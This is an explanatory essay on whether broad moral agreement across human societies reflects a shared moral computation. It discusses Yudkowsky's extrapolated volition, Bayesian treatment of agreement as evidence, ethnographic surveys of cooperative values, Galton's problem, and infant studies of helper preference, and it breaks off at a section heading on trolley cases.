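# Broad moral agreement among humans, and whether it shows a shared moral computation

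## What it means to say that humans share a moral computation

People in very different societies agree in praising some acts and condemning others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives two beliefs that are almost universally accepted, at least among ethicists: that pain is bad, and that parents are responsible for taking care of their children. People were once divided over a few practices, above all slavery, that they now condemn almost unanimously. They still disagree about others, such as capital punishment, abortion and eating meat, and so do people who have spent their careers studying them.

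Broad moral agreement among humans has several competing explanations. Natural selection may have given humans similar social emotions. Societies face similar problems, and similar rules solve them. Some agreement follows from the meanings of words, since "murder" means wrongful killing and anyone who understands the word will agree that murder is wrong. Customs also spread by conquest and imitation. Another explanation is that humans share a procedure for moral reasoning, and that people who argue about right and wrong are all trying to find out what this procedure would return if it ran without mistakes.

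A moral computation is the procedure, described abstractly, that takes in a situation and returns a moral verdict. The procedure need not be conscious, just as a child can tell a grammatical sentence from a garbled one without being able to state any rules of grammar. The shared-computation thesis is the claim that most humans' procedures are similar enough for their idealised verdicts to agree on most moral questions. Idealised, or extrapolated, verdicts are those people would reach if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better.

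Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, gave the idea of morality as a computation its best-known form in the *Metaethics Sequence*, a series of blog posts he published mostly between June and August 2008. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what sort of property goodness is, rather than which things are good.

### "Right" as the name of an output

*The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with an imaginary machine whose only purpose is to save children's lives. The machine searches forward from its available actions and marks every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from situations in which a child lives and marks whatever leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan. If its builders labelled the backward search's marks "should", the word would mean only "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky proposes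 that the human "should" works the same way but stands for something far larger, a "huge blob of a computation" that takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether people control their own lives, and much else that nobody can write down in full.

The blob includes both a person's present values and a specification of which arguments would sway that person. Yudkowsky can therefore regard his present values as approximating the morality he would have after hearing every argument, though he adds the condition "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

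*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively, gives a later and clearer statement of the view, under the name extrapolated volition. It compares moral judgment to counting. Suppose six apples lie on a table. No apple carries a tag reading "6", and a physicist who took the table apart would not find the number six in it. There are still six apples, because a definite function, "count the apples on the table", returns 6 when applied to that table. This is true even when nobody is looking, and people who miscount can count again and correct themselves. Even someone deeply confused about the nature of numbers knows enough to reject the suggestion that the number of apples is a paperclip. On this account, "right" also names the output of a logical function applied to states of the world, though the function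 is much more complicated than counting.

The analogy with counting is weaker when it comes to checking the answer. Anyone who doubts a count of apples can pair them off against pebbles, and can state the rule for counting if challenged. But nobody can write down the moral function, and we can check its output only against the judgments of other humans, who are built along the same lines. If they all erred in the same direction, their agreement would still look like confirmation.

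Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) argues that a person can be wrong about what is right even if "right" means whatever his own moral function returns, because having a procedure is different from knowing its output. A Turing machine (an idealised computer) with six states and two symbols can be described in a few lines, yet one such machine writes about 4.64 × 10^1439 ones before it halts. Similarly, a person can have a morality without knowing what it implies. Someone who condemns abortion may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive. He may have drawn the boundaries of personhood badly because he was confused about consciousness and never met the argument that would have cleared up the confusion. His religious upbringing may still influence his judgment, even though he no longer counts it as a good reason. Or he may hold a mistaken theory of what morality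 is, and have derived rules from it that he would otherwise drop.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose criticism had prompted *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, replied with a harder case. Some people are so stubbornly irrational that no fact or argument would change their minds. If their morality is what they would believe after hearing the facts and arguments, then it contains their errors, and nobody can call them mistaken, as Chappell wanted to. The natural fix is to idealise further, by imagining these people with better reasoning as well as better information. But each such addition makes the result less clearly their own morality and leaves more to whoever designs the idealisation.

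The opposite worry is that the account makes a thing right as soon as somebody wants it. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested summarizing the account as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) rejects this summary by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is meant to answer "What is 2 + 3?" and the second is meant to answer "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" Only the first can be wrong, because whatever the second displays is the correct answer to its question. Yudkowsky holds that people resemble the first calculator, because they ask what will keep their friends from getting hurt, and "whatever I end up deciding" doesn't answer that question.

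Suppose a pill would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. If "right" meant "whatever I approve of at the time", you could reason that the murders would be fine once you had swallowed it. On the fixed-computation account, the pill changes which function your brain follows but not the output of the function you now mean by "right". Your altered self would want to do something other than what is right. Similarly, a drug that made you see seven apples on a table that held six would not change the number of apples.

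Ord was not satisfied, and asked in a reply where each person's fixed question comes from. If someone's preferences change, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she wrong either before or after it? Arbital accepts that the meaning would differ, and ties the function to each person "at a single moment in time". The account then has to distinguish a good argument from a bad pill. Both alter the brain, but the argument is supposed to reveal what is right, while the pill only replaces the question. Arbital proposes that the function also contains the person's own standards for telling valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hijacks the viewer's brain. That seems the right place to look for an answer, but it also means that two people with identical values and different standards of argument could reach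 different moral conclusions.

### The directions of idealisation

Arbital lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person, with a homely case for each.

- Knowledge. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, and you bring that, because you expect your friend would want it if she knew what you know about the refrigerator.
- Arguments. A man wants revenge on the Capulets. A long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations over time might talk him out of it, even if he learned nothing new about the Capulets.
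- Reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. A campaigner believes that she wants green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of her heart. A printout of her own emotions would show how much of the campaign is bitterness towards people who wear them, and she would change her mind.

The last direction, more self-control, is the most open to dispute. It means some parts of a person control others, and choosing which parts should be in control is already a moral choice.

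*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) includes a further condition in its older list of idealisations. It proposed that a superintelligent machine should take its goals from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky included the last condition because real people develop in company, and a model of somebody reasoning alone in a padded cell would be a poor model of that person. This condition matters for the shared-computation thesis because people who grow up together influence one another, which could produce agreement among minds that began with quite different functions. Convergence among people extrapolated separately would be much better evidence that they shared a function to begin with.

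Yudkowsky also graded extrapolations by distance. A person would readily agree with a short-distance result once somebody explained it. A medium-distance result would look obvious in hindsight only after extended education and argument, and a long-distance result would be incomprehensible to the person as he is now. Claims about what everyone "would" agree on are therefore easier to believe when the distance is short.

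### A definition and an empirical claim

Readers often confuse two claims about a shared moral computation. The first defines each person's idealised morality as whatever the extrapolation returns for that person. The second is that these idealised moralities largely coincide across the human species. Either claim could be true without the other. The definition could hold even if the extrapolation returned a different result for every person. And an evolutionary psychologist might expect human judgments to converge after reflection but deny that the word "right" refers to the point of convergence.

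Readers disagree about whether Yudkowsky asserted the second claim. One commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* thought it fairly clear that he takes the blobs to be universal across all humans. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* read him the same way and objected, asking what data had persuaded him of such psychological unity and why anyone should ignore the spread of differences in moral computations. The posts offer some support for this reading. Bob and Sally, the imaginary disputants of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, presume that they are asking the same question "until proven otherwise". Yudkowsky also advises against ever telling another human that the two of you have nothing to argue about. He would reserve that remark for a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that cares only about the number of paperclips.

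The 2004 essay supports a more guarded reading. In its central formula, the machine acts on human wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so convergence may or may not hold on a given question. Where it doesn't, the machine should leave humanity's options open. Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement to counter it. He treated it as a matter of degree, in which a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. His example of an approximate forecast had between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. He worried that perhaps only a fifth of people would care about niceness when extrapolated, and he called rule by the other four fifths "a real possibility". He thought it "quite unlikely" that everyone would converge on a single grand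 moral theory, and he allowed that his own extrapolated volition might disagree with humanity's.

These passages are hard to reconcile with the reading that all humans would agree about everything. Yudkowsky's remaining claim is a presumption, strongest in 2008, that most people's moral functions overlap a great deal. He supports it with an argument that complex brain design must be universal within a species. The shared-computation thesis turns that presumption into a claim about most humans and most questions, which is definite enough for evidence to count for or against it.

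### The neighbouring theories

Arbital lists three ideas in academic philosophy that are closely related to extrapolated volition. Reflective equilibrium, developed by Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, is a method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit each other. Extrapolated volition resembles this method carried to completion, but adds the claim that "right" refers to the result. Ideal advisor theories, associated with John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, identify what is good with what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want or recommend. Ord's rejected summary was close to such a theory. Frank Jackson's moral functionalism holds that moral words refer to whichever properties fill the roles those words would have in a community's fully worked-out moral beliefs. Yudkowsky's theory differs from Jackson's in starting from a single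 mind rather than a community.

Robust moral realism is the view that moral facts do not depend on the attitudes or make-up of any mind. On that view, people could agree widely because they have discovered the same facts, as when astronomers in different countries find the same comet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes relativism as the view that what it takes for a moral sentence to be true varies between speakers, depending for instance on each speaker's social group.

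Extrapolated volition is hard to place between realism and relativism. Arbital classes it as cognitivist, meaning that moral statements can be true or false, and as a form of moral realism, because there is a fact of the matter about how right a thing is. Critics who commented on *Morality as Fixed Computation* called it relativism, because no neutral standard ranks one person's moral computation above another's. Much of this dispute depends on whether humans do share a moral computation. If they do, the view works much like realism among humans, since two people who disagree are disputing a single answer and at least one of them is wrong. If their computations vary widely, the view is a form of relativism with an unusually demanding account of what each person's standards are. Even perfect agreement among humans would not extend to a paperclip maximiser. Arbital concedes that no moral argument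 would move such a machine, but denies that this amounts to a disagreement, because the machine does not compute what is right.

### Three kinds of agreement

The thesis predicts idealised agreement, which means that people would give the same verdict at the end of the extrapolation. Nobody can run the extrapolation, so researchers can only infer idealised agreement from two kinds of agreement they can observe. People are in actual agreement when they give the same verdict now, for whatever reason. They are in reflective agreement when they give the same verdict after weighing facts and arguments.

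People can agree on actual cases while using different procedures to judge them. The rules "double it", "square it" and "add two" all return 4 when given the number 2, so an observer who saw only that case might conclude that they were one rule. Given 3, they return 6, 9 and 5. Similarly, two societies that both forbid theft may do so for different reasons, one to protect owners from harm and the other to protect a chief's authority. The difference will show only when both judge an unusual case.

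People who disagree can also be using the same procedure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, but if conditions in the two societies differ, both verdicts may follow from the same more basic principles. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" when it would persist in the most favourable circumstances that human inquirers could hope to achieve. According to the shared-computation thesis, roughly this kind of disagreement is uncommon. But there is no agreed list of the shortcomings that ideal circumstances would remove, so it is very hard to identify radical disagreement, or to be confident that people would agree in those circumstances. Many philosophers, for instance, count the influence of emotion on judgment as a distortion, while others think that emotions sometimes help people to see what matters.

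Reflective agreement is therefore the best evidence available, but it can mislead. People who reflect together have often read the same books, which may explain more of their agreement than the reflection does.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

The usual way to measure what a piece of evidence does for a hypothesis is to compare how strongly rival hypotheses predicted it. Let E be an observed agreement, H one explanation of it and K another. Bayes' theorem then gives

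P(H|E) / P(K|E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|K)]

The left side is the odds of H against K after the observation, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it. E changes the odds only through the second factor, the likelihood ratio, which depends on how well H and K each fit the agreement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared moral computation would make a certain agreement 90% likely, and that cultural accident would make it 20% likely. Cultural accident explains a moral belief by a local history of transmission that could easily have gone otherwise. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If these were the only two explanations, someone who began with even odds should now put about 82% on the shared computation. Someone who began at nine to one against it should now give it one chance in three, and so still think it less likely than cultural accident.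 But suppose the alternative is evolved dispositions, such as an inherited tendency to care for one's young, and that these would also make the agreement 90% likely. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the agreement would not favor either explanation, however many societies share it.

Disagreement is also evidence. On the same invented numbers, its probability is 0.1 if people share a moral computation and 0.8 under cultural accident, so a case of disagreement favours cultural accident by eight to one. A defender of the thesis may legitimately answer that the people in question were ignorant or confused, and would have agreed after idealisation. But if people who share a computation often disagree through ignorance, the thesis predicts actual agreement less strongly, so agreement is weaker evidence for it. If the probability of agreement under a shared computation falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for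 example, the ratio from a case of agreement drops from 4.5 to 2.5.

Robust moral realism has a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the existence of moral facts alone predicts hardly anything about how much people will agree. Predicting agreement takes a further premise, such as David Wiggins's suggestion that under favourable circumstances people will converge on whatever is true. The shared-computation thesis also needs a further premise, that the judgments people make now follow the output of their idealised function closely enough to be a guide to it.

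The strength of the evidence also depends on whether societies reached their verdicts independently. If two societies with no contact reach the same verdict, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, the combined ratio is about 20. If the second society took its law from the first, the match is likely under both hypotheses, so the second case adds almost nothing. Counting the countries that forbid a practice can therefore greatly overstate the evidence when many of them inherited one empire's legal code or signed the same treaty. This is relevant to arguments from history, such as that of the philosopher Michael Smith, who cites slavery as a question that people once debated intensely and now largely agree on.

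Once we know how widely people agree, the next thing to establish is whether their agreement grows or shrinks when they reflect. This is also the most likely way to distinguish a shared moral computation from evolved dispositions. A disposition to quick verdicts gives no particular reason to expect those verdicts to survive argument, whereas people who share a whole moral computation should either keep their common verdict or abandon it in the same direction. If, to use invented figures, agreement had a 0.7 probability of surviving reflection under a shared computation and 0.4 under evolved dispositions, its survival would favor a shared computation by a ratio of 1.75. That is modest evidence, and it disappears if evolution has also shaped which arguments people find persuasive.

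## Helping, loyalty, fairness and property in the ethnographic record

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether all societies accept any of the same moral rules. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle was slighted and condemned by at least one whole society. David Hume, in 1751, traced moral judgment to a feeling that nature has given to all humans, and he listed justice, courage, friendship and fidelity among the qualities that people in every nation esteem. Jesse Prinz, whose view was closer to Locke's, concluded in 2007 that if universal moral rules exist, nobody has identified them yet. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tried to settle the question by collecting anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies and counting the passages that presented any of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good or bad.

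### Seven problems of cooperation

The seven behaviours come from the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules are solutions to problems that recur wherever people live together. The list of problems comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always another's loss. Cooperation is possible in non-zero-sum games, where some combinations of choices are better for everyone than other combinations.

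- Helping kin. A gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives who carry copies of it, as long as the cost to the bearer is smaller than the benefit to those copies. Full siblings share about half their genes, so help that costs one unit pays off if it brings a sibling more than two.
- Helping the group. In a coordination game, players gain by making matching choices, as when hunters have to arrive at the same place at the same time. Conventions, leaders and badges of membership help them to match.
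- Reciprocating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by accepting help and giving none, although both would be better off if both helped than if neither did. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of helping first and then copying the partner's last move, makes cheating expensive.
- Being brave. Rivals for food, territory or mates can settle a contest by displaying their fighting ability instead of injuring each other.
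- Respecting superiors. A contest also ends without bloodshed if the weaker party gives way, and the theory derives deference and obedience from this.
- Dividing disputed resources. In a bargaining game, two players have to agree on how to split something. If they are equally powerful, the solution is equal shares.
- Respecting property. Two rivals who both treat the first possessor as the owner have nothing to fight about.

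Natural selection produced some of these solutions as instincts, and people invented others as rules, so the theory combines two explanations of moral agreement, evolution and common social problems. It predicts that every culture will regard all seven behaviours as good, except when cooperation defeats some larger form of cooperation, as loyalty among bank robbers does.

### Sixty societies, coded by hand

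The descriptions came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. An ethnography is an account of a people's way of life, usually by someone who has lived among them. Curry and colleagues used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions, including the Maasai, the Copper Inuit, the Highland Scots and the Trobriand islanders. Each society had to be covered by at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and studied by an ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year with a working knowledge of the language.

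The researchers gathered 3,460 paragraphs, some from what the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms and others from keyword searches. Two of them read every paragraph and judged whether each of the seven behaviours appeared as good, as bad or not at all. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. After discussion, 761 paragraphs remained. These yielded 962 observations, because one paragraph can praise several behaviours.

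In 961 of the 962 cases, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to their ethnographer, they admire open theft because it shows that the thief is dominant and does not fear others' aggression. Seven other paragraphs show the Chuuk valuing respect for property. Curry and colleagues therefore treat the case as a clash in which admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property.

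The number of societies in which the coders found each value ranged from 54 for property (90%) to nine for fairness (15%). On average, they found praise for 4.4 of the seven behaviours in each society. Sixty societies and seven behaviours make 420 combinations, and the coders found no evidence either way for 156 of them, more than a third. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this to thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven values (a correlation of 0.43). That is plausible, but the missing cases still can't be counted as agreement.

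The gaps matter most for fairness. Suppose a quarter of the world's societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources. The probability that nine independently picked societies would all approve would still be 0.75^9, or about 7.5%, so the record can't confidently rule this out. For property, with 54 societies, the probability would be 0.75^54, which is less than one in a million. Experiments fill part of the gap for fairness. In their supplement, Curry and colleagues cite Joseph Henrich's team, who had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Henrich's team found some fairness in all 15 societies, but the amount varied with how much people traded in markets and relied on cooperation in daily life.

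The coders' disagreements also affect how common each value appears to be. In 9,982 decisions, the independent coder and the two authors agreed 87% of the time. But most of the behaviours are absent from any given paragraph, so people ticking boxes at random, at the coders' usual rates, would have agreed about 70% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

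A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The overall kappa was 0.58, which is conventionally considered moderate. On fairness the coders also agreed about 87% of the paragraphs, but chance alone would have produced 85%, so kappa was only 0.14. The authors and the independent coder both found fairness in 22 paragraphs. The independent coder, who counted sharing in general as fairness, found it in another 148, and the authors found it in another 37. All three then resolved their differences through discussion, so the final figures have no independent check. However, no coder ever marked as good what another had marked as bad, so these disagreements do not cast doubt on the figure of 961 out of 962.

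The choice of words is a bigger threat to this finding. Under the coding instructions, a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as praise, and Curry and colleagues included "loyalty", "brave" and "coward" among their search terms. Such words already imply approval or disapproval. If a people despised a man for charging the enemy alone, their ethnographer would probably call him reckless, and nobody would code the passage as disapproval of bravery. Similarly, calling something property roughly means that other people may not simply take it. Some of the 961 observations may therefore be no more informative than the agreement that murder is wrong.

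### A machine reading of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to all 256 societies in the archive that had paragraphs indexed under ethics. This was too much text to code by hand, so they built dictionaries of words associated with honouring or violating each of the seven values. They started with their own suggestions and those of five colleagues, added related words from WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, and then removed the mistakes. A program calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs belonged to each dictionary.

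They tested the program by comparing its results with the earlier hand-coding of 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies. The program was right about 80% of the time, but mostly on paragraphs that it correctly left unflagged. The human coders had found family values in 138 paragraphs. The program caught 110 of these and wrongly flagged 469 others, so about four out of five of its flags for family values were false. Kappa ranged from 0.25 for family down to 0.08 for fairness.

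The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value. The program's figures for bravery also include generosity, which the hand-coders left out.

| Value | By hand, 60 societies | By program, same 60 | By program, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
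| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |

Alfano and colleagues argue that because the proportions of moral words hardly differ between the two groups of societies, the program probably makes similar errors in both, and the values are probably about as common in the other 196 societies as in the original 60. But the program found every value less often in the other 196, by 7 to 19 percentage points. Differences between regions accounted for less than 6% of the variation in any value.

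The program scores praise and blame alike, so a sentence that says helping your family is good gets the same score as one that says it is bad. The family dictionary also contains neutral words such as "clan". The extension therefore shows that ethnographers discuss these subjects nearly everywhere, but it adds no evidence that people everywhere approve of the behaviour.

Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several more cases of admired theft. Among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle is "an exploit to be proud of". On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, the relatives of youths who raid another village's gardens consider it a good joke. The victims in these cases are outsiders, but Pashtun parents in one study encouraged children to steal from each other, and Greek shepherds admired an uncaught animal thief even when they were his victims. The !Kung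 of southern Africa, according to their ethnographer, place no value on fighting, and their heroes are healers. Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as competition between values, with courage outweighing property in the thefts.

They also found two ethnographers who contradicted each other about the Navajo. One reported that the Navajo expect people to repay every debt and favour, and the other that they give help freely and have no notion of a moral obligation to return it. At least one of them must have misjudged or overgeneralised, and most societies have no second account that could reveal such a mistake.

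### What a record of praise leaves out

Even a perfect version of the survey would record only whether people praise a behaviour. If a moral computation weighs seven values, the survey suggests that each weight is positive, but it does not measure the sizes of the weights, which decide the hard cases. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so two societies that share all seven could still disagree whenever two of them conflict.

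Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this. They had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse, and that some treated revenge as an overwhelming duty while others put group solidarity first. In a comment printed with their article, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

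Broad categories can also hide opposite verdicts. The coders counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises as reciprocity, so a vengeful society and a forgiving one could count as agreeing. Earlier surveys found wide disagreement about revenge itself. Custom prescribes revenge in 48 of 80 societies, and people accept vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate in 90 of 168.

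People can interpret fairness just as flexibly. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the article, describe an experiment by Peter DeScioli and colleagues in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. Both players approved of fairness, but each interpreted it in the way that gave them more money. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

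The survey also leaves out scope, the set of beings that a rule protects or binds. The coding guide defines respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who robbed their neighbours but never each other would count as respecting property. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies differed over who could own what, and that in some, people could own other people. *Culture and morality* (Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on living populations that found similar differences. In this research, Chinese participants were less likely than Westerners to stand up for a victim of unfair treatment with whom they had no direct relationship. They were also more likely to call uncivil conduct, such as disrespect to parents, immoral, while Westerners more often used the word for harmful acts.

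Curry and colleagues conclude that Hume was right and Locke was wrong. They have a strong case against the view that whole societies despise helping one's family or leaving a neighbour's goods alone. But Locke was writing about principles and Prinz about the rules people live by, and rules specify who owes what to whom. Societies still disagree at that level of detail about revenge, ownership and theft from strangers, so Hume's position looks best when morality is described in the most general terms.

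### Galton's problem

Societies that share an ancestry, or that have traded, fought or intermarried, may share a custom because they got it from the same source. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. A simple formula can be used to calculate how much this problem reduces the evidence from 60 societies.

Suppose a researcher measures something in n societies, that each measurement has variance σ², and that every pair of societies has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is then (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]. If m societies were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent societies that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

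m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 60 societies and an assumed correlation of 0.1, m is 60/6.9, or about 9. Adding societies with the same correlation hardly helps, since 256 would count as 9.7 and no number could count as more than 10. Reducing the correlation to 0.02 helps much more, since the original 60 would then count as about 28.

Nobody has measured the right value of r for these data, and the real correlations are higher between neighbours than between distant peoples. The 60 societies were spread widely to keep the correlations low, though Curry and colleagues concede that this does not fully solve the problem. If a custom goes back to the earliest human populations, every living society may have inherited it. The ethnographers' accounts are not independent either, since many ethnographers read the same books and most of the archive is in English, so they may have described very different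 peoples in the same moral vocabulary.

Galton's problem does not make cultural accident a good explanation for all this agreement. Suppose, as in the invented example used earlier, that each independent case of agreement favours a shared moral computation over cultural accident by 4.5 to one. Nine such cases would favour it by more than 700,000 to one, though this is only a rough guide, because the formula for m describes the precision of an average and is being applied here to likelihoods. But evolved dispositions and common social problems may predict the agreement just as well as a shared computation does. Agreement among independent societies would therefore help to rule out accident, but it cannot show that people share a whole procedure for moral reasoning rather than a few useful dispositions.

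### Bloom's objections

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in another comment printed with the article, praised the data but was unsure what would falsify the theory. He mentioned utilitarian friends, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare and argue that family ties have no special moral weight, and communities of anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such cases in the ethnographic record and found none, so these views are probably outliers. They suggested that people with few family commitments might be more likely to hold such views, or that the views might be new moralities that will fail because they do not sustain cooperation.

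This answer is reasonable for predicting what societies praise, but less satisfactory as evidence about a shared moral computation. Bloom's utilitarian friends argue for their view, while the sample of 60 societies contains very little about what people thought after hearing arguments against their customs. A rare view that survives reflection could be better evidence about idealised verdicts than a common one that nobody has questioned.

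The theory's exception adds to Bloom's worry. If a people condemned some cooperative behaviour, a defender could always say that it conflicted with a more important form of cooperation, as Curry and colleagues said of the Chuuk. To test the theory properly, its defenders would have to say in advance which form of cooperation a given society will treat as more important.

Bloom also asks why people moralise cooperation at all. Most of us like ice cream without thinking that liking it is a virtue, and rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong. The need to cooperate therefore can't by itself explain why humans have morality. Curry and colleagues answer that moral judgments feel objective because whether an act promotes cooperation is an objective matter, and because the demands of morality come from other people. Someone acting alone can rely on personal preference,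 but people who want to cooperate need to agree on a standard. This explains why treating cooperation as a duty would be useful. The explanation works whether or not people really have such a duty, and evolutionary debunking arguments start from this point.

Bloom also objects that much of morality has little to do with cooperation. People everywhere care about the treatment of the dead, he writes, and no culture is morally indifferent to masturbation, infidelity and bestiality. He finds it implausible that people who are outraged at a man caught having sex with a pig think he is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues reply that rules about corpses may protect the living from infection, and they match sexual rules to each of the seven problems. In their account, incest harms kin, marriage is teamwork in raising children, infidelity breaks an exchange, eloping defies one's elders, monogamy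 shares out mates equally, and poaching someone's partner resembles theft. They suggest that bestiality is shameful because it advertises an inability to attract a mate.

One of Curry and colleagues' less convincing suggestions is to place rape under property, on the ground that some societies have treated it as a form of theft. That may explain certain old laws, but it leaves out the injury to the victim, which is what most people now condemn. With seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, researchers could also fit nearly any rule to one of them afterwards. Curry and colleagues accept that researchers still have to test these ideas.

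Survey data suggest that people in different countries agree less about sexual questions than about cooperation. In their supplement, Curry and colleagues cite a study by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban of answers to the World Values Survey from about 90 countries. Differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variation in how people judged lying and similar offences against cooperation, but 22% for homosexuality and other reproductive matters.

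Bloom offers hitting as a simpler counterexample. He expects that any community would hold someone to account for punching a stranger in the face. Curry and colleagues deny that harm is a basic category of wrong. In their view, people condemn harm that damages cooperation, such as battery, approve of harm that protects it, such as punishment, and are neutral about some harm in war and in competition for mates. Bloom thinks a dislike of physical attack may be at the core of morality, and he cites experiments in which even the youngest babies seemed to find such attacks wrong.

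### Helpers and hinderers in infancy

Studies of infants could help separate the effects of evolution from those of culture. A six-month-old has had little time to learn what the surrounding society praises, so a preference for helpful characters at that age would suggest that the preference comes before most moral teaching.

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who watched a character try and fail to climb a hill preferred a character that helped it to one that hindered it. In a later version by Hamlin and Karen Wynn, a puppet tried to open a box to get a toy while one puppet helped and another interfered, and 75% of nine-month-olds reached for the helper.

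Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried the box experiment twice, once following the original as closely as possible, and neither attempt reproduced the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper. If three quarters of infants that age preferred helpers, only about one in 500 experiments of this size would find 16 or fewer who did.

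The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in 37 laboratories on five continents, and could analyze data from 567 of them. About 49% chose the helper, no better than chance. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier work had suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

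The result's implications for infants' moral dispositions in general are less clear. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), including Hamlin, cannot tell whether infants lack the preference, the hill scene fails to bring it out, or something about the COVID-19 pandemic affected the babies. Many infant measures are also unreliable, since the same baby may respond differently on another day.

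Results since then have been mixed. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), infants looked more at the helper in a different scene, involving a ball. The researchers suggest that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill or the box, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, which gives each infant a single choice between two characters. In a second experiment, they found only mixed evidence that infants could evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently.

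But McMillan and colleagues point out that a longer look could reflect surprise, interest or confusion as well as preference. By 11 months, infants have also had nearly a year of experience with people who help them. A large effect in infancy can also depend on culture. In the consortium's first project, infants generally preferred the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults in most cultures use with babies. The recordings were in North American English, and infants growing up with that language showed a stronger preference than the others.

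## Harm as a means, as a side effect and by accident

The ethnographic record shows what people praise, but little about how they get from the details of a case to a verdict. Psychologists study this step by changing one detail of an imaginary case at a time and checking whether people's verdicts change. They have mostly varied whether a death is a means of saving other people or only a side effect, and whether someone did harm on purpose or by accident.

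### Three runaway trolleys

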